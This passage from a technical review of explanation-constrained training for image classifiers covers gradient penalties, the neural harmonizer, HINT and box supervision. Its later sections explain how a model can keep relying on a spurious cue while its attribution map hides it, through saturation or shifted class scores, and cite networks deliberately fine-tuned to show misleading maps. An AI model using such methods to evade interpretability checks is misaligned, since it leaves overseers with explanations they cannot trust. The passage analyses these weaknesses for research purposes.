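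A penalty removes only the cues that someone has noticed, and Rieger and colleagues found another cue that they hadn't marked. In a rough count, a ruler or similar measure appeared in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, and both the ordinary network and the penalised one had learned to use it.

### An expert in the loop

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, train a model with repeated corrections from an expert. The program selects an image and shows the expert its prediction and attribution map. The expert corrects either one if necessary, and training continues with the correction. They applied this method to a leaf disease of sugar beet, using 2,410 images of healthy and infected leaf discs on agar, a nutrient gel. Some images were ordinary colour images, and others were hyperspectral, recording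 many more wavelengths, including infrared.

A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two categories) of 99%. That seemed suspiciously high, and the Grad-CAM maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently. A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so Schramowski and colleagues marked everything except the leaf. They applied Ross and colleagues' penalty to the gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

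Balanced accuracy on the original images fell from 99% to 95%, as expected when a network loses a cue that also works on the test images. No images without the cue existed, so Schramowski and colleagues made some by replacing the background with an average colour. When they took the average from the background, the penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 87%. When they took it from whole images, accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 82%. The penalty helped in both tests, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the fill colour. For the ordinary colour pictures, no penalty strength between 0.1 and 1,000 made the network ignore the background completely. The disease is harder to see at the wavelengths they record, so the network had less evidence to use instead of the background.

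They also retrained a network on five PASCAL VOC categories after marking the copyright tag on the horse photographs. The maps stopped highlighting the tag, and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs of horses also had the tag, so some of the drop may be because the network no longer used it.

Counterexamples let a model learn from an expert's marks without using an attribution map in the loss. Schramowski and colleagues also made these, by copying a training image, keeping its label and putting random values in the marked region. On a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per image and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. Counterexamples don't require input gradients or second derivatives, but they enlarge the training set.

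### How the methods compare

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods under the same conditions. The table gives test accuracy for four of them.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
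| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| contextual decomposition penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

On both decoy sets, the input-gradient penalty and counterexamples about matched the accuracy of training without decoys, which was 98.8% and 89.1%. None of the six methods improved accuracy on the skin lesions, so success with planted swatches poorly predicts the benefit on medical images. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) combines several of these methods and reports substantial improvements from pairing a Grad-CAM penalty on wrong regions with a reward for right ones.

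A gradient penalty also has a theoretical weakness. If every watermark in the training set has a brightness of 0.8, the penalty can make the score flat at 0.8 and leave it steep at 0.4. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, show this with a network trained on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should matter. The boundary between the categories was vertical next to each training point, as it should be, but curved in between. Making the whole model very smooth fixed the problem, but so much smoothing can lower accuracy. They therefore change the marked pixels directly and train the network to withstand the worst change:

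loss(x) + α · max_ε loss(x + ε ⊙ m).

Here m is 1 in the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and no entry of ε may exceed a chosen size. Finding the worst ε exactly is usually impossible, so programs use random noise, a gradient search or, for small networks, a guaranteed bound. Ross and colleagues had avoided such changes because someone has to decide which changes make sense for the data.

Changing the pixels works less well when the marked region is large. Heo and colleagues give a linear example with D irrelevant inputs that each equal the correct answer, and one relevant input that equals it plus noise of variance 1/K. Training with random noise on the irrelevant inputs gives them a combined weight of D/(D + K). If K is 10, this weight rises from 0.5 for 10 irrelevant inputs to 0.99 for 990, because the noise averages out across many inputs. Heo and colleagues report that combining perturbations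 with the gradient penalty worked best, with 20% to 90% fewer errors than the best earlier method across four datasets. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that its own method beat gradient regularisation on all three of its datasets with spurious features.

The newest comparison is less favourable to penalties on attribution maps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a coloured patch, a matching type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then tested the networks on images where the cue was random. Constraining the attribution map raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average. Adding training copies that showed only the object, with the rest replaced by an average colour, raised it by up to 4.8 points. Both approaches use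 the same masks, but the second removes the cue from some training images, so the network has to classify them without it.

The gains varied widely around these averages. They were greatest when the cue was a strong predictor, and there was almost nothing to gain on images without a planted cue. The figures may also be slightly optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each penalty strength by the model's accuracy on the test images with random cues. A developer who doesn't know the cue would have no such images.

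### What the marks cost

Drawing masks by hand for a whole training set is rarely practical, but a simple rule can sometimes mark the regions instead. The physiologist in the sugar-beet study needed only one rule for all the images, and Rieger and colleagues found the patches by colour. Such rules work when a cue occurs systematically and is easy to pick out, but they can fail in particular cases. Rieger and colleagues noticed, for example, that their penalty seemed to work less well on patches close to skin colour.

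Marking a small sample may also be enough. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) used boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images in Waterbirds-100, where the background is a spurious cue for the type of bird. This improved accuracy overall and on waterbirds shown on land, the hardest group. Schramowski and colleagues list how many corrections a new problem needs as an open question. Friedrich and colleagues note that people usually find it easier to identify wrong regions than right ones, which favours penalties over rewards.

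### Cues with no location

A mask can't separate a tint from the object, because the tint covers both. Squaring the gradients makes the problem worse. Suppose a watermark of 500 pixels adds 2 points to the dog score, with each pixel contributing equally. Each gradient is 2/500, and their squares add up to 0.008. If a tint adds the same 2 points equally through all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, the squares add up to only 0.00008, even with the whole image marked. A penalty strong enough to stop the model from using the tint would also suppress the gradients on the dog's pixels.

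Rieger and colleagues tested such a cue with ColorMNIST, where each digit has its own colour in the training images and the colours are inverted in the test images. An ordinary network classified 0.2% of the test images correctly, as did one trained with a gradient penalty. A network trained with a penalty on expected gradients reached 10%, the level of guessing, because it gave every image the same answer. For this task, Rieger and colleagues also used contextual decomposition to penalise the contributions of single pixels, which can carry colour but not shape, and accuracy reached 31.0%. That is far below the 97.2% that the same method achieved on Decoy MNIST.

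Penalising single pixels is unlikely to work as well for texture, because texture, like shape, depends on patterns across neighbouring pixels. The colour casts used by Dembinsky and colleagues were also hard to correct. Showing only the object helped less than it did with patches, because the object kept its tint. Constraining the map came closer to matching that method with colour casts, but its gains were small and inconsistent. When developers know that colour is the problem, changing the images is simpler. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting ColorMNIST to a single colour channel would solve the task. Randomly tinting the training images would serve the same purpose where some colour information is worth keeping.

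## Training a model toward the parts people use

Penalising a classifier for using marked regions can stop it from relying on a watermark, but doesn't determine what it uses instead. It might then recognise dogs by the snout, the tail or the texture of the fur. Human importance maps contain more information than marked regions because they also rank the parts of the object. Several groups have therefore added a loss term that penalises differences between a network's attribution map and a human importance map.

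Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding large gradients, partly because nobody knows how large they should be. The later methods avoid this problem by comparing relative values, such as the order of the regions. But Ross and colleagues also objected that a relevant part can have a small gradient, and that objection still applies to the later methods.

### Attention modules trained on ClickMe maps

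Linsley and colleagues used their ClickMe maps to train an attention module, a small group of extra layers that computes a mask and multiplies the network's feature maps by it. Their module, GALA (global-and-local attention), combines a value g_c for each feature map c, computed from averages over the whole image, with a value s_hw for each position (h, w). The mask is

A_hwc = tanh(a_c·(g_c + s_hw) + m_c·g_c·s_hw),

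where a_c and m_c are learned weights and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They put the module into six layers of ResNet-50 and minimised

cross-entropy + λ · Σ_l ‖ R_l/‖R_l‖ − A_l/‖A_l‖ ‖.

Here R_l is the ClickMe map, shrunk to the 14 by 14 grid of layer l, and A_l is the mask's strength at each position, combined over the feature maps. Dividing R_l and A_l each by its length ‖·‖ leaves only their relative values to compare.

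Linsley and colleagues trained one set of networks only on the images with ClickMe maps, and another on all of ImageNet, where 196,499 of about 1.28 million images had maps. The agreement figures come from the networks trained only on images with maps.

| Network | Error, ClickMe images | Error, full ImageNet | Agreement with ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 28.6% | 43.6% |
| with GALA, no maps | 53.9% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
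| with GALA and boxes | 58.1% | 27.2% | 76.4% |
| with GALA and ClickMe maps | 49.3% | 26.2% | 88.6% |

The ClickMe maps lowered the error by 4.6 percentage points on the smaller training set and by 1.1 points on the full one. The "boxes" were rectangles drawn around the ClickMe maps, so they covered the same area without the detail inside it. They made the network less accurate on the smaller set and almost no different on the full one, so the detail in the maps seems to have mattered.

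The agreement of 88.6% is less impressive because training had fitted the mask to maps of this kind. Even a map of the wrong photograph would score about 31%, since two players' maps had an average correlation of 0.18 for different photographs and 0.58 for the same one. When Linsley and colleagues applied the ClickMe maps directly to ResNet-50's activations, without a module, agreement was 31.2% and the error fell only from 63.7% to 61.3%.

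A mask also differs from an attribution map because the network computes it before the class score, and later layers can ignore what it highlights. Combining the feature maps also discards the sign, so a mask value of −0.9 counts as much as 0.9. Linsley and colleagues therefore also examined smoothed gradients, which are more relevant to the decision, for 200 images. They compared the gradients only by eye, and those from the network trained with ClickMe seemed more concentrated on animals' faces and on the tyres and headlights of cars.

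### Training gradients instead of attention

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested whether training a network's attention is enough. Selvaraju had also led the work on Grad-CAM. The task was visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about a photograph. Such programs often rely on the question alone, answering "yellow" when asked the colour of bananas even if the bananas in the photograph are green. The human maps came from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. These maps covered about 6% of the dataset.

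The method, HINT (human importance-aware network tuning), compares rankings of regions:

1. An object detector proposes regions of the photograph. Each region's human importance is the average of the human map inside it, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside.
2. The program computes the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to each region's features, and adds up the entries.
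3. It finds every pair of regions that the two sets of numbers rank in opposite orders.
4. For each such pair, it adds the difference between the two gradients to the loss, alongside the ordinary loss for the answer.

Suppose again that people give the snout, ears, tail and watermark the weights 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the four-region classifier's gradients for them are 0, 0, 1 and 2. Five of the six pairs are in the wrong order, and their gradient differences of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 add up to a ranking loss of 7. Deleting the watermark term from the classifier lowers the loss to 2. But halving every gradient would also lower it, to 3.5, without changing the order of any pair.

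Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a dataset whose common answers differ between the training and test questions, so guessing from the question works badly. HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73%. When they applied the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights, accuracy was 39.37%, no better than without the loss. On a standard test, HINT raised accuracy slightly, from 62.85% to 63.38%.

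Selvaraju and colleagues argue that attention training fails because the layers after the attention step can still ignore the photograph. To check, they hid regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the gradients.

The gain on VQA-CP was by far the largest on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45.21% to 67.27%. Accuracy fell from 11.96% to 10.61% on questions about numbers and rose only from 42.98% to 45.88% on the rest. Since yes/no questions have only two answers, some of the gain could come from a change in how often the network answers "yes", and later researchers have disputed whether the human maps caused the gain. In a network trained on the standard dataset, the rank correlation between gradients and human maps also rose only modestly, from −0.09 to 0.18.

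### The neural harmonizer, step by step

Fel and colleagues applied gradient training to ImageNet classifiers, using ClickMe maps. They call their training routine the neural harmonizer. Fel presents it as a way to make models reason more like people. For each training image with a ClickMe map, the program does the following:

1. It computes the input gradient g.
2. It makes a Gaussian pyramid from g and another from the human map h. A Gaussian pyramid is a series of copies of a map, each more blurred and smaller than the last.
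3. At each level, it standardises both maps by subtracting the map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. It replaces negative values with 0, which leaves only the areas above the map's average.
5. It measures the distance between the two maps, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
6. It adds up the distances over the levels and combines the total with the cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights θ.

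With P_i for level i of the pyramid, z for standardisation and a raised plus sign for the positive part, the loss is

L = λ₁ · Σ_i ‖ z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(h))⁺ ‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ · Σ_k θ_k².

The pyramid is useful because ClickMe players painted with wide patches, so their maps aren't accurate to the pixel. Suppose the human map for a row of four cells is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the gradient map is (0, 1, 0, 0). The maps differ at full size, but if the next level averages neighbouring pairs, both become (0.5, 0) and the distance between them is zero. The total loss therefore penalises a near miss less than a gradient at the other end of the row.

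The four-region example shows the calculation at one level:

| | Snout | Ears | Tail | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human weight | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Standardised, positive part | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient magnitude | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Standardised, positive part | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.51 |

The human weights have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.58, and the gradients have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The distance is √(1.26² + 0.63² + 0.30² + 1.51²) = 2.09. Halving every gradient would leave this distance unchanged, so a network can't lower this loss just by shrinking its gradients, as it can with HINT.

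Saturation remains a problem. If the watermark's weight is reduced from 2 to 1, the distance falls slightly to 2.00. But if the weight is reduced to 0, the distance rises to 2.24, because the tail is then the only region with a gradient and standardisation raises its value to 1.73. With the rest of the classifier fixed, this term would therefore favour keeping half of the watermark's weight, although people give the watermark no importance.

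To bring the distance close to zero, the snout and the ears need gradients of their own. For example, it falls to 0.48 for the classifier

f = 1.5·snout + 1.5·ears + tail.

This classifier no longer uses the watermark, but when one part of the head is hidden, the other can't fully make up for it. A dog with a visible snout and tail but its ears out of the frame now scores 2.5, compared with 4 in the original classifier. The cross-entropy term works against this loss of redundancy if the training photographs include enough dogs with hidden ears.

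### What harmonization changed

Fel and colleagues harmonized three convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetB0) and a vision transformer. They trained on all the ImageNet training images, but applied the map term only to those with ClickMe maps. Training took about a day on eight cores of Google's AI chips.

The vision transformer's map agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0's agreement also rose substantially, but its accuracy hardly changed. These results show that agreement doesn't have to fall as networks become more accurate.

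Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from other parts of the training. Fel and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet-50 with the same settings but without the map term, and found that both networks matched their published accuracy. They don't report this check for the vision transformer, so its 4% gain is weaker evidence that the human maps improved accuracy.

The test of map agreement used new photographs but the same kind of map (ClickMe) and the same measure (the input gradient) as the training, so successful training should produce a large rise. The rise does show that the networks learned something that applies to new images. They can't have achieved it just by moving their gradients to the centre of every photograph, because the average ClickMe map, which is brightest in the centre, scored below DenseNet121's 38%. Agreement also improved on Clicktionary maps, which come from different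 photographs and a game played with human partners, although the players in both games chose the parts they thought informative.

The 72.6% figure also depends on dividing by 0.66, the correlation between two halves of the players. Dividing instead by 0.89, the estimated maximum for a noiseless model, gives about 54%. By either measure, the harmonized transformer's maps match the human ones far better than before, but still differ from them considerably.

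In the talk *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Serre (2025), a member of the same group, reported that the method had worked on every architecture the group had tried. Serre concluded that the poor agreement of ordinary networks probably comes from their training data and tasks, and has little to do with their architecture. But the results show only that these architectures can produce human-like maps when training rewards such maps. Architecture may still influence which features a network learns without that reward.

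### Tuning attention on mouse movements

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained a vision transformer's attention weights instead of its gradients. The human maps came from Salicon, whose mouse movements stand in for eye fixations and don't show which parts people use for recognition. Knights started with ViT-B/16, a standard transformer already trained on ImageNet, and changed only the weights in its self-attention layers, about a third of the total. The loss was

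L = (distance from the original model's final class token) + KL(attention rollout, human map),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The first term keeps the final vector close to what it was before tuning. The second changes the attention rollout.

As a control, the experiment included a second model trained with the same human maps, but with each map assigned to the wrong photograph. If an effect also appears in this model, it can't come from information about what people look at in a particular picture. It could come from people's general tendency to look near the centre, for example, or from the extra training itself.

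The tuned model's rollout maps matched the human maps better than those of the original and the control on all five measures. Knights also tested for three known tendencies in human viewing:

| Measure | Original | Control | Tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for animate regions | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Preference for small objects | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Spread of the map, in bits | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |

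The first two rows give differences in attention density, for example between animate and inanimate regions. The preference for animate regions rose by 0.008, but half of that rise also occurred with the mismatched maps. Knights reports that the tuned model's density on animate regions was significantly higher than the other models', but its density on inanimate regions rose by about the same amount, from 0.30 to 0.33, so most of the change was a shift toward objects in general. The preference for small objects changed direction but remained less than a third as strong as in people. The maps also stayed very spread out. An even map of 224 by 224 pixels would have a spread of 15.61 bits, and tuning closed only about a tenth of the gap to the human maps.

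Accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted ones and on ObjectNet, a set with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. Knights tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, and found that the data favoured "no difference" by factors of 222, about 243 and 89.

The design of the loss largely explains this. The model computes its class scores from the final class token, through a last layer that Knights left unchanged, and the first term of the loss penalizes changes to that token. If tuning left the token exactly as it was for every possible image, every class score would stay the same, and so would every occlusion, gradient and integrated-gradients map, however much the rollout changed. The more closely the first term preserves the token, the less the tuning can change what the classifier relies on.

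### What a change in attention rollout can show

To the objection that the model may only have learned to imitate where people look, Knights replies that the loss had no term for animals or object size, and that a model that only imitated people would be unlikely to reverse its preference for large objects. But the human maps contain both the animal and the size preferences, so a model that learned to predict those maps for new photographs would reproduce them. The reversal is evidence that the new attention pattern generalises to new images, but not that the class scores depend on different parts of those images.

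Two other experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. In the experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, attention weights poorly predicted the effect of hiding regions, and training them didn't help, though the model wasn't a vision transformer and they didn't use rollout. Fel and colleagues computed rollout maps for their vision transformer. Their correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary model and 0.38 for the harmonized one, even though harmonization had more than doubled the agreement of the gradient maps. Gradients can therefore change a lot while rollout stays nearly the same, and there is no reason to expect that training which changes the rollout will change the gradients to match.

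Knights provides evidence that a transformer can mix information from its patches in a somewhat more human-like pattern without losing accuracy. Comparing occlusion maps from before and after tuning would help show whether the model's decisions also depend more on the parts people look at.

Knights repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, and the result was much worse. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation between its maps and the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11. He concludes that transformers are especially suitable because their attention weights are separate from the layers that store visual features. But the two experiments differed in more than the type of network. ResNet-50 has no attention weights, so Knights used Grad-CAM maps instead, which depend on a class score. He also changed the strength of the map term, the learning rate and the part of the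 network he trained.

The training was meant to raise map agreement, so the fall in agreement suggests that this particular training failed. Linsley et al. and Fel et al. both improved ResNet-50's agreement with human maps without losing accuracy. Knights's two models may differ because rollout is easy to change without changing the class scores, while changing a Grad-CAM map is more likely to disturb the decision.

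### Boxes as cheaper supervision

Human importance maps take a lot of work to collect. ClickMe needed more than a thousand players, although Serre reports that a new round of the game had covered about 99% of ImageNet by early 2025. Many datasets already have boxes around their objects, and *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* tests whether these can replace more detailed marks. It compares four map losses on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object.

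| Loss | Effect inside the box | Effect outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | pulls every pixel toward the same high value | pulls attribution toward 0 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | pulls every pixel toward the same high value | none |
| Squared penalty, adapted from Ross and colleagues | none | pulls attribution toward 0 |
| Energy loss | rewards a larger share of the total, wherever it falls in the box | reduces the share of the total |

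The Energy loss is the negative of

E = (positive attribution inside the box) / (positive attribution in the whole image).

The integrated-gradients map of the four-region classifier has values of 1.5, 1.5, 1 and 2. A box around the dog contains the first three, so E = 4/6, or about 0.67. Deleting the watermark term raises E to 1.

A box usually contains some background, such as the grass between a dog's legs. The L1 and cross-entropy losses raise attribution on that grass to the same level as on the snout. The Energy loss doesn't constrain how attribution is distributed within the box, and the paper reports that its maps concentrated on features of the object. The paper also reports that the Energy loss was robust when only 1% of the training images had boxes or when the boxes were too large. To save time, each training step used the map for only one of the categories present in an image.

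Selvaraju and colleagues also tried HINT on a network that writes captions, using existing object outlines in place of human importance maps. The rank correlation between the network's map and the outlines rose from 0.008 to 0.17, but the quality of the captions barely changed. A standard measure of caption quality rose from 0.90 to 0.92 on a test with unfamiliar combinations of objects and fell from 1.06 to 1.04 on the ordinary test.

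### Maps made by other models

A vision-language model, trained on images together with text, can map the parts of an image that match a written description. Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, gave such a model the word "digit" and had it map every image in two altered sets of handwritten digits. They then trained a small convolutional network to match its class activation maps to the vision-language model's maps. The network trained only on the maps for the first 11 to 13 of 30 passes through the data, then on the maps and the labels together.

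On Decoy MNIST, with its grey corner patches, test accuracy rose from 52.8% to 96.2%. Methods that use manual annotations reached 97.2% to 99.0%. However, Yang and colleagues also gave the model words for the background, including "corner", "patch" and "corner patch". They didn't have to draw masks, but they still had to know about the spurious cue.

On ColorMNIST, accuracy rose from 0.1% to 64.9%, compared with 31.0% for the contextual decomposition penalty. This is surprising because the maps mark locations, and colour has no location of its own. Yang and colleagues had reduced each map to a thin band along the digit's outline to encourage the network to use shape, but the pixels in that band are still coloured, so the map doesn't rule out using colour. Perhaps training on the maps first taught the network to detect edges before training on the labels could reward it for using colour. Yang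 and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple images and that the vision-language model may have biases of its own.

Serre describes how his group trained a small vision transformer without using maps as training data, by having it predict the next frame in smooth sequences showing everyday objects from changing viewpoints. This brought the network's maps closer to human ones, both for those objects and on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the network to name the objects raised its accuracy but not its agreement with people. Serre calls the results very preliminary, since they come from a single network.

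### Using the object or using the snout

Training with boxes leads to different classifiers than training with human importance maps. Suppose three versions of the dog classifier ignore the watermark, and a box covers the whole dog. The distances below are between each version's gradients and the human weights of 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in one level of the harmonizer.

| The classifier relies on | Share of attribution in the box | Distance from the human map |
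|---|---|---|
| the snout only | 1 | 0.79 |
| snout, ears and tail equally | 1 | 0.90 |
| the tail only | 1 | 2.24 |

All three versions use only the dog, so comparing them with the box can't tell them apart. Comparing them with the human map separates the tail from the snout, but a classifier that uses only the snout matches that map slightly better than one that uses all three parts. The snout-only classifier would fail on a dog facing away from the camera, so closer agreement with people's maps doesn't always make a classifier more reliable.

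The better map depends on the purpose of the training. A developer who wants a bird classifier to stop using the water behind the bird needs only a box around the bird, and has little reason to discourage the classifier from using the feet as well as the beak. A researcher who wants a model of human vision needs to know which parts people use. A vision-language model may be able to outline a snout on request, but someone still has to learn from people that they use the snout.

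## Whether training changes the decision or only the map

Whether the target is a box or a human importance map, explanation-constrained training acts on the model's attribution map, and researchers hope that the model's decisions will change with it. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The map shows which parts of an image the classifier relies on.
2. Training changed the map.
3. So training changed which parts the classifier relies on.

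Ross and colleagues wrote that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations faithfully describe that behaviour.

The second step is easy to check by computing maps for new photographs, and the harmonized networks pass that check. The first step is harder to check, because the map must still be faithful after training. Testing an attribution method on ordinary networks doesn't guarantee this, because those networks weren't trained to produce particular maps. Explanation-constrained training rewards any change that brings the map closer to the desired one, even if the change makes the map less faithful.

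### Two ways to hide the watermark

Suppose "cat" is the only alternative to "dog" in the four-region example and always scores 4. With all four regions present, the dog score is 6 and the probability of "dog" is 0.88. Without the watermark, both categories score 4 and the probability of "dog" is 0.50. The classifier could be changed in at least two ways, each of which would remove the watermark's gradient without changing either probability.

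One is to make the watermark saturate at half its full strength, by replacing 2·watermark with 2·min(1, 2·watermark).

The other is to subtract 2·watermark from every class score. The dog score then no longer depends on the watermark, but the cat score becomes 4 − 2·watermark. A watermark now helps "dog" by lowering the cat score instead of raising the dog score. The gap between the two scores is the same as before for every image, so no probability changes.

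The table compares these classifiers with one that really has lost its watermark term. The last two rows are for a dog photograph with all four regions.

| | Original | Saturated watermark | Shifted scores | Watermark term deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the dog score at the watermark | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the dog score when the watermark is removed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "dog" with the watermark | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
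| Probability of "dog" without it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues at the watermark | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |

The last three classifiers all appear to have stopped using the watermark when judged by the gradient of the dog score, but two of them still use it. Occlusion and integrated gradients detect the saturated watermark and give it 2 points. But if they are applied only to the dog score, they also miss the watermark when the scores are shifted.

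The penalty of Ross and colleagues uses log-probabilities, so shifting the scores can't lower it. In the original classifier, strengthening the watermark raises the log-probability of "dog" at a rate of 0.24 and lowers that of "cat" at a rate of 1.76. The two changes add up to −1.52, which squares to 2.32. The shifted classifier has the same probabilities and therefore the same penalty. Saturation can lower the penalty, because a watermark with no local effect on any class score has no local effect on any probability.

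With a penalty strength of 1, the total loss is 2.45 for the original classifier, 0.69 for the one without the watermark term, and 0.13 for the one with the saturated watermark. The loss is lowest for the classifier that still relies on the watermark but whose attribution map doesn't show it.

Training may not find that classifier, because it changes the weights in small steps, and lowering the watermark's weight also reduces the penalty. On Decoy MNIST, the penalised network must have largely stopped using the swatches, because its accuracy recovered on images where they were useless. But the networks that Heo, Piratla and colleagues trained on points in a plane did something close to saturation. Their boundaries were correct at the training points and curved between them.

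The harmonizer's loss also fails to detect the saturated watermark. The classifier 1.5·snout + 1.5·ears + tail was 0.48 from the human weights. Adding the saturated watermark term doesn't change the four gradients, so the distance stays the same, even though the classifier now gets 2 of its 6 points from the watermark.

### Which output the map explains

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show how general the shift is. If g is any function of the image, adding it to every class score S_k leaves the probabilities unchanged:

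exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k).

Adding the same function g of the input to every class score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. But it adds the gradient of g to the input gradient of each class score, and the gradient of g can have any pattern. A gradient map of a class score can therefore show almost anything without any prediction changing.

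*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Heat maps of its class scores tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the category, while heat maps of the probabilities stayed the same. The alteration was deliberate, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could also produce networks with the same outputs and very different score gradients.

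Explaining the probability would avoid the problem, but the probability hardly responds to small changes when a network is very confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based and integration-based methods localised better with class scores, while methods based on class activation maps tended to do better with probabilities. A compromise is to explain the difference between the dog score and the average of all the class scores. A shift shared by all the scores cancels out of this difference, and the difference doesn't level off near certainty as a probability does.

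The gradients of log-probabilities can also change a lot while the log-probabilities themselves barely change. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapid ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the cross-entropy loss. The ripple changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the gradient at a pixel by up to m·ε, which is 10 when ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000. Making the network smooth limits such ripples.

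Score gradients are so free to vary that it is puzzling they look sensible in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class score also defines a probability distribution over images. For the dog class, this distribution comes from taking exp(S_dog) for every possible image and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The gradient of the dog score points toward images that are more typical of dogs under this distribution. They hypothesize that the maps look good when this distribution resembles that of real photographs.

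To test it, they trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. One version had an extra loss term that pulled its implied distribution toward the real one, and another had a term that pushed it away. They then replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured how well the network's accuracy held up. Accuracy held up better in the first version than in the ordinary network, and worse in the second. The first version's maps also did better than the ordinary network's maps when they tested both on the ordinary network.

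If one network's map describes a second network better than the second network's own map does, the first map must contain a good deal of information about the images. Part of the advantage may come from smoothness, since a smooth map leaves connected patches of the object visible. The network with better maps was also less accurate, at 72.20% against 78.01%, although Srinivas and Fleuret found settings that reduced accuracy less. They advise against using score gradients to interpret a classifier's decisions.

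For harmonization, it therefore matters which output the training differentiates. Fel and colleagues define the map as the gradient of the network's output f(x), without specifying whether f includes the softmax. In the harmonizer's documentation, Serre Lab's *Training*, the loss function defaults to the standard cross-entropy from the Keras software library, which expects probabilities unless configured otherwise. That suggests a network ending in a softmax, but the page omits the body of the function, where the gradient is computed, so it remains unclear which output is differentiated.

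If the harmonizer differentiates class scores, a network could lower the map loss by adding a general detector of animal faces to every score. ClickMe players marked the face on nearly every animal, so the gradients would also match their maps on new photographs, as well as the Clicktionary maps. But the network wouldn't rely on the face any more than before to choose between a greyhound and a whippet. If the harmonizer differentiates probabilities, this shortcut isn't available, although the network could still lower the loss through saturation.

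### Networks trained to show misleading maps

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three ImageNet networks to change their maps while keeping their accuracy. In one experiment, they tried to lower the Grad-CAM values of the regions that had originally ranked highest. They then counted how many of 10,000 new images met a threshold for success that they had set themselves.

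| Network | Images with successfully altered maps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 96.0% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 98.3% | 74.4% | 73.1% |

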